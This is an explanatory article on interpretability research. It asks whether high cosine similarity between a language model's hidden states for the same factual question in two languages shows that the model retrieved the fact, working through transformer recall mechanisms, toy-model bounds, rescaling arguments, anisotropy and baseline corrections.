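# Does cosine similarity between hidden representations show that a language model has retrieved a fact?

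## Hidden representations, cosine similarity and what counts as retrieving a fact

Large language models answer many factual questions without consulting any outside source. Training leaves the facts somewhere in a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix how it computes, and a prompt has to bring the right fact out again. That act of recall is what researchers who study the insides of these models mean by knowledge retrieval. (Fetching documents from a database goes by the same name and is a different subject.)

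A language model recalls facts by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called vectors, and nobody can read a fact off those numbers by eye. Researchers instead ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the vectors it computes for each version, usually by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors line up. How strongly a high score suggests that the model found the same fact both times depends on what the vectors contain and on which of several things "found the same fact" means.

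### One prompt through a transformer

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,619 facts in 17 languages and phrased each as a question with a fixed ending, such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:".

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts this text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A table supplies a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to each of them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

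$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

This formula leaves out the normalisation steps. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The term $m$ comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The vector $x_i^{\ell}$ is the token's hidden state, or hidden representation, after layer $\ell$. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, so the Canada prompt, with about eleven tokens, produces more than 500 hidden states.

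The prediction comes from one corner of that grid. The final-token state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, here the colon. After the last layer the model compares this state with the unembedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. If $h$ is the final-token state and $u_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$, then the score of $t$ is the dot product $u_t \cdot h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

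$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}$$

If "Ottawa" has the highest score, a model that always picks the top token prints "Ottawa".

One hidden state yields one token, though, and answers are often several tokens long. Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, and it answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The two names begin with the same token in Chinese, so a check of the first token alone would have marked this answer correct.

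### Cosine similarity, layer by layer

For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For $u = (10, 1)$ and $v = (10, -1)$, the dot product is 100 − 1 = 99, each vector has length √101, and the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Doubling $v$ to $(20, -2)$ doesn't change the cosine, because it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

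To make a similarity curve, a researcher starts with matched pairs, that is, two prompts that ask for the same fact, such as the Canada question in English and in Chinese. The model processes each prompt separately. At every layer the researcher takes one vector per prompt, computes the cosine for each pair, and averages over the $N$ pairs in the dataset:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\!\left(h_n^{\ell,\text{en}},\, h_n^{\ell,\text{zh}}\right)$$

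$S(\ell)$ tends to rise to a plateau in the middle layers and fall in the last ones. In Wang and colleagues' curves for BLOOM and LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, the plateau is around 0.8. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports the same plateau and decline across several models, languages and datasets, though the early-layer values vary a good deal.

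Many studies represent each prompt by its final-token state, since the prediction comes from it, so the early values vary with the last token. In LLaMA2 the colon is usually a token of its own, so an English and a Spanish prompt that both end in a colon start from the same embedding at that position. Their early similarity is therefore high before the model has processed anything about Canada. Chinese and Japanese use a different colon, and the early similarity is lower there. BLOOM often fuses the colon with the word before it, which lowers the early values for many pairs.

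The alternative is to average the hidden states of all tokens in the prompt. *LinguaMap* (2026) does this, arguing that token-by-token comparison is very sensitive to how each language splits into tokens, but acknowledges that averaging hides differences between individual tokens. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of a chain of reasoning and plots correctly and incorrectly solved problems separately. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) divides the similarity of matched pairs by the similarity between different questions in one language. A value of 0.8 may therefore not mean the same thing in different studies.

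Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the logit lens appear alongside these curves. CKA compares the internal geometry of two whole sets of hidden states and gives a single score, so it cannot isolate one pair of prompts. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's hidden state, as if that layer were the last, and shows which tokens would score highest.

### How a fact reaches the output

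The usual account of factual recall goes back to experiments on models of the GPT-2 generation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on each factual prompt in three ways: normally, with noise added to the subject's embeddings, and with the same noise but one hidden state restored to its normal value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. The MLPs' contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name.

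Geva and colleagues asked how the fact then gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions and measured the effect on the prediction. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation had its effect in earlier layers and cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject had its effect in later layers and cut the probability by up to 60%. Together, the two studies suggest roughly the following sequence for the Canada prompt.

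The early layers enrich the subject by adding information associated with Canada, including Ottawa, to the hidden state at "Canada". When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to GPT-2's state for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Next, the relation, "capital", reaches the final token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the object, Ottawa, from the enriched subject into the final-token state. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update pointed to the eventual answer in 68.2% of queries, and at least one MLP's update did so in 31.3%.

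Multilingual models need one more stage, expression, which turns the extracted object into tokens of the target language. Wang and colleagues place object extraction in LLaMA2 at about layers 12 to 28 and the change into the target language after that. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar order in Llama-3.2-3B. The English answer led the logit lens rankings at about layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it only at the very end.

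Later work has supported the general outline but complicated the details. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found that MLPs play the early role at the subject in two of three multilingual models, and that both MLPs and attention extract objects. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), facts about cities sit in similar layers whatever the language of the prompt. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that those built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, rely more on early attention than on early MLPs. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the newer work as showing several mechanisms whose effects add up, spread over the subject, the relation and the last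 token.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most thorough check in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They froze the subject's hidden state at some layer, fed the frozen copy to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which fits the older account. But most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for over 80% of facts they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the answer. It is unknown whether a model uses this second set in an ordinary run. They also say that "retrieval" has no good definition in this literature, since it could mean a gradual build-up or the moment the answer becomes available.

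If this account is right, the model looks up Ottawa at the token "Canada", fairly early, whereas a final-token curve measures cosine similarity at the colon, which receives the result later. The plateau that such curves show in the middle layers may reflect the result of retrieval or just the arrival of the relation, and the curve alone does not separate the two. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues worked out the stages on facts that the models got right, so the account is less informative about what happens when recall fails.

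### Four claims that a high cosine can support

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares final-token states for English and Chinese versions of reasoning problems, finds high cosine similarity in the last layers, and infers that the model forms "functionally equivalent causal representations". In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) use much the same measurement to study models after further training meant to remove specific facts. They are more cautious, writing that layer-wise similarity "does not directly measure knowledge retrieval", though they think the two may be correlated. The two interpretations differ in how far down the following list they go.

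1. The two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
2. The two vectors encode the same information.
3. The model has retrieved the same fact for both prompts.
4. The retrieved fact determines the output.

The measurement establishes only the first step, and only for the layer and token position where the researcher took it. Each later step needs its own evidence, because it can fail even when the one before it holds.

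Go back to the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Suppose the first coordinate carries everything that the English and Chinese versions of the Canada question have in common: someone is asking for a capital, and the answer comes next. Suppose the second coordinate separates Ottawa from Toronto. The cosine is 0.98, and the vectors differ on the one thing that the question asks about. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates and nothing forces them into this arrangement, but the danger isn't imaginary. When Wang and colleagues paired the capital of Canada in one language with the capital of Spain in another, the similarity at around layer 9 stayed close to that of matched pairs. (Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share a few dominant directions, raises the cosine of quite unrelated prompts too.)

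Next, suppose the two vectors encode exactly the same information, "capital" and "Canada", but not "Ottawa". On the staged account, every successful run passes through a state like this before object extraction, and some unsuccessful runs may never get past it. In Lu and colleagues' test, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 21.3% of the multilingual prompts correctly, and in 78.3% of the failures the logit lens showed no correct English answer in the middle layers either. The answer could still have been present, since the logit lens only approximates what a state encodes. Still, two such prompts could have very similar hidden states because the model has represented the subject and relation in both questions, without retrieving an answer to either.

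Even if a hidden state encodes Ottawa, the model may not have recalled it. If we add "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before the English question and leave the Chinese one unchanged, the two final-token states might both encode Ottawa, even though the model copied it from the prompt in English and recalled it from its parameters in Chinese. Both questions might also lead the model to the wrong answer, Toronto, in which case the vectors would be similar even though the model had retrieved no fact.

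The last gap, between reaching the right answer in the middle layers and outputting it, is the best documented. When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, its middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but it output the Chinese for "Toronto". Lu and colleagues found that in 21.7% of their model's errors, the right answer appeared in English in the intermediate layers but the final answer was wrong. They then added one fixed vector, computed from the difference between translation prompts and factual prompts, to the final-token state at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers from 39.56% to 67.74%. Cosine similarity measured in the middle layers would have missed these errors because they arose later.

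A model can retrieve Ottawa for both prompts and print it correctly, yet its final-token states will still tend to drift apart in the last layers because one answer is in Latin letters and the other in Chinese characters. Low cosine similarity in those layers is therefore no evidence that retrieval failed. To show that a retrieved fact determines the output, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes too. Activation patching does this by replacing a hidden state in one run with one from another.

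## What the mathematics guarantees and what it does not

At the last layer, a high enough cosine between two final-token states limits how far their outputs can differ, because token scores and cosines both come from dot products. The cosine needed to guarantee the same top token depends on how far that token's score is above the next highest, and even 0.99 can be too low.

### A toy model with two answers

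Suppose a model's final-token state has three coordinates after the last layer, and its vocabulary has two tokens, Ottawa and Toronto. The unembedding of Ottawa is (0, 5, 0) and that of Toronto is (0, 0, 5). To keep the arithmetic simple, the model doesn't normalise the state before it computes the scores. Here are three states it might produce:

| State | Cosine with A | Score of Ottawa | Score of Toronto | Output |
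|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0 | Ottawa |
| B = (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0 | 5 | Toronto |
| C = (−10, 1, 0) | −0.980 | 5 | 0 | Ottawa |

A and B point in almost the same direction but produce opposite answers, each with a softmax probability of 99.3%. A and C produce the same answer with that same probability, even though they point in almost opposite directions.

The first coordinate causes both results. It contributes 100 of the 101 units of each state's squared length, so it almost entirely determines the cosine, but neither unembedding's output depends on it. Raising it from 10 to 100 in A and B would raise their cosine to 0.9999 without changing either output, so no threshold below 1 is safe in every model. Real unembeddings are not so completely insensitive to a coordinate, but anisotropy makes real hidden states resemble these. In the model that *Bongard* (2026) examines,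 the cosine between answer states is 0.9949 for true pairs and 0.9929 for unrelated ones.

### When the last layer must choose the same token

Let $d = u_{\text{Ottawa}} - u_{\text{Toronto}}$ be the difference of the two unembeddings. The score margin of a state $h$ is $m(h) = d \cdot h$, and the model prefers Ottawa whenever this is positive. For a second state $h'$,

$$m(h') = m(h) + d \cdot (h' - h) \;\ge\; m(h) - |d|\,|h' - h|$$

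because a dot product can never be more negative than minus the product of the two lengths. If both states have length $r$, the cosine fixes the distance between them:

$$|h' - h|^2 = r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2\cos(h,h') = 2r^2\,(1 - \cos(h,h'))$$

Putting the two lines together, both states must give Ottawa if

$$m(h) > |d|\, r\, \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(h,h'))}$$

For A and B, $|d|$ is √50, $r$ is √101 and the cosine is 100/101, so the right-hand side is 10. The margin of A is only 5, so there is no guarantee that B gives the same answer as A, and it gives the other one. With the same margin and lengths, the cosine would have to exceed about 0.9975 to guarantee the same answer.

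The states that score Ottawa and Toronto equally form a flat boundary, and A lies about 4 degrees from it. A cosine of 0.990 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so a state that similar to A can lie equally far from the boundary on the other side.

Assuming equal lengths does not limit the result, because one can always rescale $h'$ to the length of $h$. Rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Many current models do something similar with RMSNorm, which divides a state by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The bound still holds if one folds those scales into the unembeddings. A, B and C all have length √101, so dividing by length would not change which token any of them favours.

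The condition has to hold between the top token and every other token in the vocabulary, which has many thousands. Dividing both sides by $|d|\,r$ expresses the margin as a fraction of the largest one a state of length $r$ can have, which occurs when the state points straight along $d$. To satisfy the bound, the margin must exceed 63% of that maximum at a cosine of 0.8, and 14% at 0.99. A's margin is 7% of the maximum, which is too small at either cosine.

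*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a similar lemma for small numerical differences between two implementations of the same model: the top token cannot change if its margin exceeds the spread of the changes in the scores. Averages hide this dependence on the margin. An implementation could agree with the reference on more than 98% of prompts overall and still change the top token on over 20% of the prompts in one subset, because a small change in the scores is enough when the margin is small. A mean cosine over a dataset likewise doesn't show how many of the pairs are near a boundary.

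The bound isn't much use as a test, since anyone who has the last-layer states and the unembeddings can compute both outputs directly. But it gives a sense of how strict a real guarantee would have to be, even at the last layer, where conditions are most favourable.

### Why the bound stops at the last layer

Most claims about shared retrieval concern the middle-layer plateau. Attention in later layers can still read the hidden states at the subject tokens, so those layers don't depend only on the final-token state.

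Suppose that at some middle layer, the state at the final colon of the Canada prompt contains "capital" but nothing yet about the country. The same question about Spain could then produce an identical state at its final colon. The cosine between the two states would be exactly 1, but the later layers would still extract Ottawa in one run and Madrid in the other, because they read different states at the subject tokens. So the middle-layer cosine at the final token cannot by itself bound the output.

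If the hidden states at all positions are close, the difference in outputs is bounded, but the bound must allow for how much the later layers can magnify a difference. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) derives such a bound for inputs with different tokenisations. Its constant combines the sizes of the attention matrices, the feed-forward weights and the output weights, and part of it grows with the number of tokens. These factors compound over layers. If each of 20 remaining layers could at most double a difference, the bound would have to allow for growth by a factor of about a million, even if the actual growth were tiny.

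Without a guarantee, one can still try to estimate the effect of a change in the hidden state. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) did this to predict which rewordings of a multiple-choice question would make a Qwen model choose a wrong option after it had answered the original correctly. The method used derivatives to estimate how the change in the hidden state halfway through the network would affect the score margin. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates failures from successes, was 0.683, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The margin on the original question alone reached 0.869, without any information about the reworded question. Combining that margin with the size of the middle-layer change and its growth by the final layer gave 0.907. The result is evidence against this particular approximation, not against derivatives in general, but it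 suggests that much of what decides the answer happens between the middle layer and the final layer.

Theoretical work on the opposite inference, from similar outputs to similar representations, is also mostly limited to the network's final representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only the last representations before the softmax, because existing mathematical results apply to those.

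### The same outputs with different cosines

We can multiply the second and third coordinates of every state in the toy model by 10 and divide the same coordinates of both unembeddings by 10. State A becomes (10, 10, 0), B becomes (10, 0, 10), and the unembeddings become (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Every score stays the same, but the cosine of A and B drops from 0.99 to 0.5.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, pointed out this freedom to rescale in recommender systems. The models they analysed learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Stretching the user vectors along any coordinate and shrinking the item vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged. In one version of the model, one such scaling gives every pair of different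 items a cosine of exactly 0, while another gives quite different similarities.

Whether the vectors can be rescaled freely depends on how the model was trained. If training penalises only the size of the combined user-item matrix, any scaling is as good as any other. If it penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, similar to weight decay in deep learning, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. But Steck and colleagues note that the cosines from a unique solution are not necessarily the best guide to meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

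Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the missing normalisation. If the vectors must have length 1, the rescaling is no longer possible, and cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is exactly half the squared distance between them, which is the identity behind the bound above. Cosine is therefore a good measure of distance on the sphere, but a small distance still doesn't guarantee the same answer. When A and B are shrunk to length 1, they are as close as before and still lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

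Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the rescaling argument to hidden states. He took two small trained image classifiers, applied an invertible linear map to the layer before the output, and undid it in the output weights. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other.

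The cosines in a trained transformer are less arbitrary than those in a recommender system. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, rotates all the hidden states passed between blocks and compensates in the weights, so the output stays the same. This works because RMSNorm depends on a state's length, which a rotation preserves. Rotations also preserve every cosine. Cain's maps stretch some directions more than others, which changes the relative lengths of different states, so the weights can't in general compensate for them. Even so, A and B show that a well-defined cosine can be uninformative about the answer.

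A different freedom affects the unembeddings, and it exists in any model with a softmax output. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that for any two unembeddings in such a model, one can build another model that gives the same probabilities for every input but in which the cosine of those two unembeddings is 1, or −1. The proof adds the same vector $v$ to every unembedding:

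$$(u_t + v)\cdot h = u_t \cdot h + v \cdot h$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to every unembedding adds $v \cdot h$ to every token's logit, which cancels in the softmax. We can therefore choose $v$ to change the cosine between two unembeddings without changing the model's output probabilities. In the toy model, the two unembeddings start at a right angle. Adding (0, −2.5, −2.5) turns them into (0, 2.5, −2.5) and (0, −2.5, 2.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 5, −10) turns them into (0, 10, −10) and (0, 5, −5), with a cosine of 1. State A still gives Ottawa a 5-point lead in both versions.

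*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), an earlier working paper, shows that subtracting the average unembedding from all of them removes the choice of $v$ but still doesn't justify the interpretation. For example, the unembeddings (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to zero, so the subtraction leaves them unchanged. The first two have a cosine of −0.98, yet for the state (20, 0) their tokens are equally likely, with nearly 50% probability each. According to Nielsen and Grivas, the informative cosines in a softmax model are those between differences of unembeddings, which determine the token rankings the model can produce. The vector $d$ in the bound is one of these differences.

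The theorem is about vectors for output tokens, not the hidden states of prompts, so it doesn't show that a similarity curve for English and Chinese questions is meaningless. Its proof doesn't transfer to hidden states either, because adding one vector $w$ to every hidden state changes the score of token $t$ by $u_t \cdot w$, which generally differs from token to token and so changes the probabilities. The probabilities stay the same only if $w$ shifts all scores equally, as in the toy model, where neither unembedding uses the first coordinate. The theorem is better read as a warning about method, because the cosine between unembeddings can change while the model's output probabilities stay the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, draws from this line of theory the principle that a measure of similarity should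 not change under transformations that preserve those probabilities.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Whether similar representations imply similar behaviour depends on the definitions of "similar" and "function". Two recent papers use different definitions and reach conclusions that appear opposite but are both correct. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) finds that representational and functional similarity can be completely independent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity.

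Braun and colleagues study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Its function is the mapping from an input $x$ to the output $W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden state is $h = W_1 x$. They describe every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible, and examine the similarity matrix that each pair produces. This matrix contains the dot products between the hidden states of all pairs of inputs.

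If the weights only have to fit the data, the similarity matrix can be nearly anything. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task while the hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the data determine a unique similarity matrix. If instead the hidden states and output weights must be as small as possible, the data also determine a unique matrix, but a different one. The same hidden states can also support different functions, because changing the output weights $W_2$ while keeping the input weights $W_1$ fixed changes the function but not the hidden states.

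The hidden representations of nonlinear networks can also change while the predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden states of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted class of every training image to stay the same. They also list changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding hidden neurons with no outgoing weights. The first coordinate of the toy model is such a neuron.

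But this result is about which networks are possible, and training may favour some over others. The digit network, which started from small random weights, had task-related similarities before anyone altered it. In the linear case, the networks that best withstand random noise in their weights are among those with a unique similarity matrix. If language model training favours robust or small-weight solutions, the similarity of hidden states may well reflect the task. That would be an empirical regularity, which researchers would have to check for the model in question. Also, cross-lingual comparisons use the same network for both prompts, so $W_2$ can't differ between them.

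Almudévar and Ortega begin with information instead of geometry. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of the same input $X$. They count as representationally similar if each contains everything about the input that the other does:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

Here $I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the information about $X$ that $Z_2$ adds beyond what $Z_1$ contains. Functional similarity is the same condition with a task $Y$, such as the correct label, in place of $X$. If the input determines the label, two representations that contain the same information about the input also contain the same information about the label, so the first kind of similarity implies the second.

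This version ignores how hard the information is to extract, so Almudévar and Ortega also prove one for a limited family of mappings, for instance linear ones. Each representation must now be recoverable from the other, without loss, by a mapping in the family, and applying one mapping after another must not lead out of the family. The proof is short: whatever a predictor can do with $Z_2$, it can also do with $Z_1$ by first converting $Z_1$ into $Z_2$. To measure how nearly a real pair meets the condition, they use the share of variance in one representation that the best mapping $\psi$ from the other explains:

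$$R^2(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_\psi \mathbb{E}\,|Z_2 - \psi(Z_1)|^2}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}$$

They compute this in both directions and keep the lower value. The theorem applies only when that value is exactly 1. In tests on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, none of them transformers, the probability of high functional similarity approached 1 as the score approached 1. Many pairs with low scores were functionally similar too, since two networks can keep the same useful information and discard different irrelevant details.

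The two results do not conflict, because they define function differently. Braun and colleagues' result concerns what a given network does with a representation, while Almudévar and Ortega's theorem concerns what someone could read from it. If two networks have identical hidden layers but different output weights, Braun and colleagues would say they have one representation and two functions. Almudévar and Ortega would call the two copies of the representation functionally similar, because a suitable predictor could do equally well from either.

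To apply the theorem to a bilingual similarity curve, one would treat the requested fact as the input and the English and Chinese states as its two representations. A mean cosine of 0.8, about the height of the plateau in BLOOM and LLaMA2, is far from enough to meet the theorem's condition. Suppose every English state is either (2, 1, 0) or (2, −1, 0), every Chinese state is either (2, 0, 1) or (2, 0, −1), and all four combinations are equally common among the facts. Each pair then has a cosine of 4/5. Yet knowing the English state doesn't help predict whether the last coordinate of the Chinese state is 1 or −1. The best prediction of either state from the other is always the average, (2, 0, 0), so $R^2$ is 0 in both directions. $R^2$ measures only what varies from fact to fact, so the first coordinate, which all the states share, raises the cosine without affecting $R^2$.

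Conversely, a low cosine does not prove that two states hold different information. If the Chinese states were the English ones rotated by 90 degrees in a plane, every matched pair would have a cosine of 0, but a rotation would recover each state perfectly from the other. $R^2$ would be 1, and the theorem would apply in full.

A perfect $R^2$ would not show whether the model has retrieved the fact. Two states that hold only "capital" and "Canada", and not "Ottawa", would also give a perfect $R^2$ because they contain the same information.

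## Similarity of matched prompts against mismatched prompts

A cosine of 0.8 between a model's hidden states for the English and Chinese versions of a question means little without knowing how similar its states are for unrelated questions. This background similarity varies widely between models. Researchers can correct for it by adjusting the vectors or by comparing matched pairs with mismatched pairs, whose prompts ask for different facts. The conclusions they can draw from a mismatched pair depend on how its two prompts differ.

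### Why unrelated prompts look alike

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of random words from different sentences in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the states pointed evenly in all directions, their average cosine similarity would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The hidden states of two words from the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than those of two random words.

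A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so one can calculate how much each coordinate contributes:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

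Some large coordinates vary a lot between tokens. They would matter less if they had the same value for every token, because they would then raise all cosines by similar amounts. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one such coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so quite different pairs of tokens now counted as similar.

They also set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions, much like the first coordinate of the toy model. These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. This complicates comparisons between factual prompts, which often all end in the same punctuation mark.

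The cause of anisotropy is still uncertain. One explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction and the hidden states drift with them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy where this explanation shouldn't apply. They found it in language models that read characters or bytes, and in most of the speech and vision transformers they tried, but not in most convolutional image networks. In some models, the average cosine didn't track the size of the mean state, so a common drift can't fully explain anisotropy. They suspect that anisotropy helps attention focus sharply on particular tokens, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

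The average cosine between different prompts varies widely among more recent models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, computed final-token states for 10,000 prompts of Wikipedia text. The average was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little across the layers they plotted, which exclude the last. All three models have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, so the number of coordinates doesn't explain the difference. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be far above the average for different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, about average in Pythia-6.9B and below average in one of those Qwen models.

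### Corrections and what they leave in place

The simplest correction is to compute the mean hidden state at a layer over a sample of prompts and subtract it from every state before taking cosines. This removes whatever all the prompts have in common, but it doesn't change how much each coordinate varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar.

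Standardising goes one step further. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of coordinate $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation, each state $h$ becomes

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance. This brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers of the four transformers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. But a measure that treats Ottawa and Toronto as near neighbours could do well on such ratings, and a measure of factual recall has to distinguish them. Standardising also gives a coordinate full weight even if the model doesn't use it.

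Standardising works on each coordinate separately, so it can miss a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. Removing the top principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, deals with that case. But Timkey and van Schijndel's results depended heavily on how many components they removed, and in GPT-2's last layer, removing components didn't help significantly, however many they removed.

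The researcher's choice of sample for the mean also determines which shared features the subtraction removes. If the sample covers many kinds of questions, the representations of questions about capitals will still have in common that they ask for a capital. Subtracting a mean taken only over questions about capitals removes that shared part too.

Another approach leaves the vectors unchanged and compares their cosine with a baseline from random pairs. Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine for random pairs. In Ethayarajh's example, if one word's states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's states are less alike than those of unrelated words, despite their high cosine. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) applies the idea across languages by comparing each Finnish sentence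 with 50 random English ones. The unlearning study by Xiang and colleagues also has a random-pair baseline.

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) calls its version the cosine gap. It subtracts from the matched mean $\bar m$ the average over all $N^2$ pairs of sentences, including the $N$ matched ones. With $\bar u$ for the mismatched mean,

$$\text{gap} = \bar m - \left(\frac{1}{N}\,\bar m + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar u\right) = \frac{N-1}{N}\,(\bar m - \bar u)$$

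The gap is only 0.1% smaller than the plain difference with the 1,012 sentences per language in that study, but it would be 10% smaller with ten prompts.

A difference of 0.1 also matters more when the baseline is close to 1. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* therefore divides the difference by 1 minus the baseline. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) replaces the 1 with an estimated ceiling for each language pair, based on the cosine between a sentence and its translation. That paper compares the outputs of a separate sentence encoder, not hidden states, and does not claim that the same rescaled value means the same thing in two language pairs.

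*MEXA* (2024) instead gives each sentence a yes-or-no score. A sentence counts as aligned only if its cosine with its own translation is higher than its cosines with other sentences. Adding the same amount to every cosine wouldn't change the result, which is why *Can you map it to English?* (2025) recommends the score for anisotropic models. *MEXA* notes that raw values can mislead because in some languages the cosines stay high for sentences with different meanings, and in others they are low overall even though translations score clearly higher than other pairs. However, a yes-or-no score ignores the margin, so 0.801 against 0.800 counts as much as 0.8 against 0.2.

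Token count can also affect the comparison in studies that average the hidden states of all tokens. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), the cosine between such averages changes with the number of tokens when the space is anisotropic, and some languages need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens as English for the same sentence. A fair baseline would use mismatched prompts with about as many tokens as the matched ones.

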